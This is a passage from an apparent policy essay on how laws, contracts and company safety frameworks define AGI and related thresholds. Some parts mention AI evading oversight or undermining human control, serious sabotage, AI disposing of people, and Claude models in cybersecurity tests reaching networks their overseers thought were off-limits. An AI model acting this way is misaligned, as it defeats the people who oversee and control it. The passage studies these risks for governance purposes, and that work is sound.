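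Regulators can still use compute as a filter to set aside thousands of small models and decide which ones to examine more closely. The EU uses it roughly this way, since the Commission can also consider other factors. California's fixed definition gives officials less room to do so.

### Recursive self-improvement as a legal category

California is also considering a category based on what AI does. In November 2026 the state published recommendations that included a power to cap *recursive self-improvement* (RSI). *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes RSI as a scenario in which a model can "design its own successor without human input".

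AB 1 would treat recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a catastrophic risk. According to Mowshowitz, SB 27 would go further by limiting the share of computing power that companies use for AI research and development and delaying the use of new models for that research. It might also limit how fast capabilities advance.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is more directly tied to the danger than training compute is, but the phrase "without human input" could create a loophole like the one in the Outer Space Treaty. A company might automate every step of its research and keep one employee to approve each new model. Read literally, the description wouldn't cover that company, even though the employee might understand almost nothing about what they were approving. The limits in SB 27 partly avoid this problem, because an inspector can measure how much computing power goes into research without deciding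 how much a human contributed.

### AGI and superintelligence in American bills

A few American texts do use the more ambitious terms. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI, whose remit includes AGI. A loose term does little harm there, because the committee only studies the subject and nobody breaks the law by building a system that fits the term.

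More depends on the definition in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It describes artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or that someone could easily modify to have, all of these features:

- it can operate autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives;
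- it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks;
- it could potentially change its own functions in ways that get around human control.

The bill's definition is much easier to meet than Bostrom's, because a system only has to match people in most domains. Many people would call a system that meets it AGI. The definition's emphasis on autonomy and objectives brings it close to that of an APS system. However, it also requires breadth, so an agent that planned well, understood power and was superhuman only at hacking would not qualify.

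The bill also has the measurement problem that the Institute for Law & AI describes. Applying "most domains or tasks" requires a list of tasks, and applying "could potentially" requires predicting changes that the system hasn't made. For other duties, the bill instead uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

Congress might also restrict what states can do. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports on a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws on AI model development for three years but has not been formally introduced. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted.

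### The contract that depended on AGI

For several years, a large amount of money depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to use its technology. According to OpenAI's published account of its structure, these rights covered only technology developed before AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, using the charter's definition, which is based on economically valuable work.

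The clause was meant to stop one investor from controlling a technology that OpenAI wanted to benefit everyone. But it let OpenAI's board end its partner's rights by applying a definition that people could interpret in very different ways.

In December 2024, the news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI once it had developed systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

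A profit figure is easier to argue about in court than human-level intelligence because accountants can count profits, though deciding what a system "could generate" still requires a forecast. As a definition of AGI, the profit test could misclassify systems. A very successful advertising program might pass while remaining narrow AI, and a system that did everything people can do might fail because competitors sold similar systems cheaply. But the test fit one purpose of the contract, because it kept Microsoft's rights in place until the investors could expect their money.

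The companies replaced the arrangement in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Several terms depended on the result:

| Term | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a total cap |
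| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, including models developed after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of Microsoft's rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned in the announcement |

The October agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI by itself. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to training compute thresholds well above the size of the leading systems of the time.

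A panel protected Microsoft from a self-interested declaration by OpenAI, but the announcement gave the panel no test for AGI. Its members would have faced the same disagreements about breadth, learning and paid work as everyone else, with far more money at stake. If OpenAI owed Microsoft $10 billion a year, to take an invented figure, differing by two years over when AGI arrived would be worth $20 billion.

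In April 2026 the companies removed that incentive. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership* gives the same terms. Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) concluded that the "until AGI" clause was gone.

Five months later, OpenAI's president said that people might reasonably feel they were in the AGI era. Under the October terms, a formal declaration of AGI by OpenAI could have started a process that ended its payments. The April terms tied the payments to a date and a sum of money instead of a question nobody could settle, so they would continue whatever OpenAI said about AGI.

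### Capability thresholds in company policies

Companies' safety policies can use more flexible tests than laws can, because each company writes its own policy and decides whether it has reached a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. One such capability is helping people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. To test for this, researchers can ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without it, and compare their success rates.

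The leading companies' policies have similar structures but set different thresholds. The versions compared here are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Company | Misuse | AI research | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons | AI dramatically accelerates research, such as by fitting two years of AI progress into one | Widely trusted AI has the access and ability to carry out serious sabotage |
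| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking | "High": like giving each researcher a capable engineer as an assistant. "Critical": full automation, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Topics for research, without the same formal thresholds |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction; hacking; harmful manipulation | AI progress becomes substantially faster, or AI can replace any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost | AI can understand its situation and evade oversight well enough to undermine human control |

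The research thresholds measure different things, so the same evidence could put a company over one and not another. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) discusses METR's November assessment of Anthropic. Staff informally reported that AI tools had made researchers twelve times as productive, but overall progress had only doubled. O'Shei argues that even when researchers code faster, they still have to wait for computing power to test each idea. A company would therefore reach a threshold based on how much AI helps each researcher much earlier than one based on the pace of progress.

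O'Shei also says the doubling crossed Anthropic's own threshold for acceleration. That may depend on whether the threshold applies to all of the acceleration or only the part METR attributed to AI.

All of these policies track advanced capability, the first of Carlsmith's conditions, but they mostly measure it by how much harm it could do or how far it would speed up research, not by whether the system outperforms the best humans. They also leave out some of the tasks that bring power. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category in April 2025, and none of the policies has a threshold for skill at political, military or business strategy.

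Planning gets less attention. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sets a separate threshold for it, although Anthropic's sabotage threshold refers to a moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation, and OpenAI lists long-range autonomy as a research topic. The lack of a separate threshold is reasonable for misuse, because a terrorist who uses a model to design a pathogen can do the planning themselves.

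DeepMind's loss-of-control thresholds come closest to covering strategic awareness. A system reaches the first level when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight so well that, without further safeguards, DeepMind couldn't rule out its seriously undermining human control. It reaches the second when this remains true even if people monitor its relevant outputs. A system at either level must know something about how people control it and be able to use that knowledge, as in Carlsmith's question about being turned off. But the thresholds don't cover whether it understands what it could do with money, allies or political influence.

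An agent could therefore combine good planning with a detailed understanding of power and still fall just below every threshold for weapons, hacking and AI research. DeepMind's policy might apply if the agent could also evade oversight, and Anthropic's might apply if people relied on it enough to make serious sabotage possible. Under OpenAI's policy, researchers who study autonomy would handle it, but no formal threshold would require a response.

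## Should risk analysts stop using the term AGI?

Most AI laws and company safety policies don't use the term AGI, so risk analysts could probably manage without it too. Whether they should depends on what they use it for. People use the term to set a goal for researchers, to mark the moment when AI changes the world, to indicate roughly where AI is heading, or to name what companies have promised to build. An argument against one of these uses may not apply to the others.

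### The case for dropping it

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the term makes researchers worse at choosing goals. People who use the same word tend to assume they have the same goal, but "generality" alone has at least eight meanings in machine learning, including the number of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it can handle and its success on data outside its training set. A team that promises a "general" system can put off deciding which of these it wants. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this a debt, because deciding later takes more work.

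They also think definitions of AGI, such as Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, contain value judgements that often go unstated. They object to OpenAI's economic definition because financial incentives can lead a field to adopt a goal with little scientific or social merit.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that a better definition of AGI would be enough, although they admit that they can't rule it out, and they credit Morris and colleagues with avoiding some of the problems. People often want AGI as a goal because it would unite the field, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would prefer many specific goals. They also think the word now has so much cultural significance that careful definitions won't stop the hype.

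This is a good argument about what researchers should aim for, but it matters less for risk analysis. An analyst can report that a company is trying to build AGI without endorsing the goal.

The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes a more political case, which does apply to risk analysts. It argues that warnings of human extinction and companies' promises both reinforce the image of AI as supremely capable. That may be true, but a warning can help a company's marketing and still be correct.

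Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* that no threshold of capability marks a sudden change in AI's effects on the world. The atomic bomb was a real milestone because nobody could doubt that it had exploded, and its use had immediate effects. They expect that AGI's arrival will be open to doubt and that its effects will not be immediate.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies have to develop products, train staff and reorganise before they benefit economically from a new technology, a process that took decades with electricity and computing. On safety, they distinguish *capability*, what a system can do, from *power*, how much change its surroundings let it make. People design those surroundings, so Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that humans must lose control once AI reaches some level of capability.

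The distinction also helps explain why AGI is hard to define. If a definition is based on AI's effects, whether a system meets it depends on the world as well as the system. For example, an AI might be unable to replace a medical researcher only because society won't let it run experiments on people. Definitions based on a system's inner workings are hard to apply, and those based on test scores encourage developers to build systems that pass the tests.

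However, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some kinds of AGI would matter. In 2025 they wrote an essay for Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with several forecasters who expect much faster change. Both sides agree that things would not be normal if developers built and deployed "strong AGI" within a decade. They define strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt and work autonomously at least as well as top humans.

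Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect this to happen, because they think such a system would have to develop through slow feedback from the real world. This forecast could be wrong. In the same essay, they expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but an AI research system has already proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, as *The Quantum Insider* reported in November 2026.

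They also accept that AI might cause a sudden change by improving itself, and want early warning of this. But a system could be AGI without being close to improving itself, or the reverse, so an analyst worried about self-improvement should track it directly.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, reaches a similar conclusion in *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*. She thinks the term was useful when all real systems were narrow, because it referred to something very different from a spam filter. She compares it to a fuzzy cloud that everyone can point at from a distance. The best systems are now inside the cloud, meeting some definitions of AGI but falling well short of others. One speaker may use "AGI" for a 2025 language model with tools and another for AI that could run civilisation without people.

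Toner recommends naming the particular change one expects and explaining why it would matter:

- Fully automated AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion.
- AI as adaptable as people could cause massive, permanent job losses.
- Self-sufficient AI would no longer need people to supply its energy and chips, so it could get rid of them.
- Conscious AI, or AI that deserved moral concern for some other reason, should change how people treat it.

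These milestones are more useful to a risk analyst than AGI because each one is tied to a consequence. They still need refining, since people could argue about what "as adaptable as people" means in many of the same ways they argue about "general".

### AGI as a direction

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, answered Toner in June 2026 by comparing AGI to a region with vague borders. As people drive closer to such a region, they disagree more about whether they have arrived, but this doesn't show that their destination was meaningless.

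People may disagree about whether a system counts as AGI because AI is getting close to it, so their disagreement doesn't show that the term is meaningless. A family driving from Paris to the Alps might start arguing about whether the foothills count only near the end of the drive, and that wouldn't mean the Alps don't exist.

Irving's comparison is a good answer to anyone who says that disagreement makes AGI an empty concept. It is less effective against Toner, who agrees that the term was useful when advanced AI was far off. She argues that it no longer helps, and analysts do need more precise terms as the technology gets closer.

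The comparison also works best if all the plausible borders are close together. Toner points out that AI's abilities are very uneven, so one definition of AGI could be met many years before another. People can also start to disagree because someone has changed a definition, and companies have commercial reasons to change theirs. Growing disagreement is therefore evidence of progress only if the definitions have stayed roughly the same.

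Another reason to keep the term is that companies have made promises about AGI. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and that summer called AGI "not a super-useful term". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman that this shift was a way to avoid regulation while continuing to build more powerful models. If critics also gave up the term, the public would find it harder to compare what a company does with its stated goals.

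Some of OpenAI's formal obligations also use the term. According to the advocacy coalition Not For Private Gain (2026), when California and Delaware let the company restructure, they required its directors to consider only its mission in decisions about safety and security. That mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI also had to keep its charter, in which it promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project comes close to building AGI first.

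Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* argues the opposite, that the vague term helps technology leaders avoid accountability. Both sides have a point, because the two obligations depend on the term differently. The rule about safety decisions applies now, whether or not anyone has built AGI. The promise to help a competitor depends on how close that competitor is to AGI, so OpenAI could avoid it by choosing a demanding definition. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the promise still stands and to describe how it would carry it out.

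OpenAI may be moving away from the term AGI. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles Altman published that year are less about AGI and more about the present. Critics still need the term to quote OpenAI's older promises.

### AGI with fixed rules

A compromise is to use the term only with a stated test. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It* suggests that "AGI" should usually come with "an asterisk, and a benchmark". Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, develops this idea into a framework for judging definitions and the claims people base on them. It has six criteria:

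- *Testability:* Could independent, competent people agree on whether a system passes?
- *Generality:* Does the definition require breadth across domains that someone fixed in advance, or success at tasks the system wasn't prepared for?
- *Autonomy:* Does it say whether the system must set its own goals or only respond to prompts? Either answer is acceptable, but silence is not.
- *Standard:* Does it specify what a system must match, such as which people and at which tasks?
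- *Stability:* If the rules change, can people still compare new results with old ones?
- *Governance:* Who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who checks it, and who can change the rules?

The first five get a score of high, partial or low. Governance gets a written description instead, because someone with a financial interest can still write a good definition. Aguilera Briones does not add up the scores, since a total would hide the differences between definitions.

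| Kind of definition | Example scored | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Standard | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at many tasks | A composite of popular claims | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Able to replace paid work | OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Position on a scale | DeepMind's levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
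| Human range of mental abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficient learning | Chollet and the ARC-AGI tests | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Refusal to set a threshold | Critics who consider intelligence value-laden | Low | – | – | – | – |

None of the definitions scores high on stability. ARC Prize, for instance, openly published a second version of its test, but scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

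Risk analysts can judge a claim that AGI has arrived by separating its definition of AGI from its factual evidence, scoring the definition, and checking whether the same evidence would satisfy other definitions. If the verdict depends on the definition, the person making the claim has to defend the one they chose.

Aguilera Briones applies this to an invented claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. Comparing a system to a "well-educated adult" leaves open whether it must match the adult on most tasks or across the full range of abilities. A system that beat the adult on 90 tasks out of 100 but couldn't remember anything from the day before would pass if most tasks were enough. It would fail the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, which uses the same adult as its standard but requires the full range.

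The 2023 claim by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig is a good real case because, unlike the announcements of September 2026, it came with an argument. They held that language models were already AGI because they were general. Agüera y Arcas has since told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity, so there is no fixed limit to what people can ask of it. Under the framework's rules, their definition would probably get these results:

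| Criterion | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testability | Partial | A chess engine clearly fails, but no test says how much breadth is enough |
| Generality | Partial | Breadth is essential, but they described the relevant kinds after the models existed |
| Autonomy | Partial | The argument implies that following instructions is enough |
| Standard | Low | It sets no level of skill for each task |
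| Stability | Low | Anyone could add or remove kinds of breadth later |
| Governance | Not scored | Agüera y Arcas works at Google, which built one of the models; no outside body certified the claim |

The factual part of the claim is correct, since the models could do a very wide range of things. But the same models were only Emerging AGI on DeepMind's scale, and GPT-4 scored 27% on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. Whether the claim as a whole is right therefore depends on whether breadth alone should be enough to count as AGI. Neither the framework nor more evidence about the models of 2023 would settle that.

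Its scores may also depend on who gives them. Aguilera Briones chose and scored all the definitions in the paper and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other people would reach the same results. Someone else could reasonably give Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition a low score for testability, for example.

Aguilera Briones worries that countries that import AI will also import its definitions. The 19 countries in one Latin American index produce about 6.6% of the world's economic output but receive about 1.12% of global investment in AI, and they rarely write the standards that others use. Aguilera Briones wants each country to be able to challenge a foreign definition and refuse changes to it, but doesn't want every country to invent its own.

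The framework's main limitation for risk analysts is that it is meant for reaching public verdicts, such as whether a contract's AGI clause applies. Aguilera Briones says that a definition meant to trigger precautions can reasonably accept more false alarms. If a precaution costs $1 and would prevent a $100 loss, it is worth taking whenever the chance of that loss is above 1%, so waiting until everyone agreed that a system was AGI would delay it far too long.

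*If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* similarly warns that very demanding definitions could lead people to say "it's not AGI" until "it flattens us". It proposes using AGI for roughly human ability and ASI for systems that can do everything the smartest people can. That would prevent some complacency, but analysts still couldn't use a low AGI threshold to identify which systems are dangerous.

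### Are the replacements any clearer?

Yoshua Bengio, quoted in Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), said AI might already have dangerous capabilities and that scientists need to evaluate them carefully. Because AI's abilities are uneven, he doubts that AGI will be the next big breakthrough. Analysts who agree with him could use Carlsmith's APS conditions or a list of specific dangers instead of the term AGI.

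The APS conditions also contain vague terms. Carlsmith and Garfinkel couldn't agree on what planning is, and "significant power" may be even harder to define. A model that is very good at hacking has little power on an isolated computer and much more if its owner gives it internet access and a bank account. Carlsmith avoids part of this problem by asking whether a system excels at tasks that bring power, not how much power it has. But someone still has to decide which tasks count and how much power is significant.

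Narayanan and Kapoor would add that people can choose not to give a capable system power. That is often true, but people don't always know what they have given it. In the cybersecurity tests where Claude models broke into real organisations, the people in charge thought the models had no internet access.

So APS moves some of the vagueness instead of removing it. This is still an improvement, because people who disagree about whether an agent plans can run experiments, such as altering its written plan halfway through a task. Experiments may not help people who disagree about whether a system is AGI, since they may already agree about everything it can do. "Significant" is more like "general", because no experiment can show how much power is enough to matter.

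Lists of dangerous capabilities can be even clearer. Researchers can measure how much a model helps novices make a biological weapon, although someone still has to decide how much help is too much. Lists can also have gaps, as the company policies do.

They don't settle who decides, either. Aguilera Briones notes that AI companies write their own capability thresholds. OpenAI's leaders make the final decisions under its policy, and Anthropic has said it aims for independent external review. Neither company gives the affected public a role in judging whether a model has crossed a threshold.

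Risk analysts should therefore stop using AGI as a threshold, but they don't need to avoid the word. If a company promises AGI by 2028, an analyst can quote the promise and ask what the company means by AGI. In their own forecasts, analysts should state what the AI will be able to do, such as run a research laboratory or break into a well-defended network without help, and what harm could follow.
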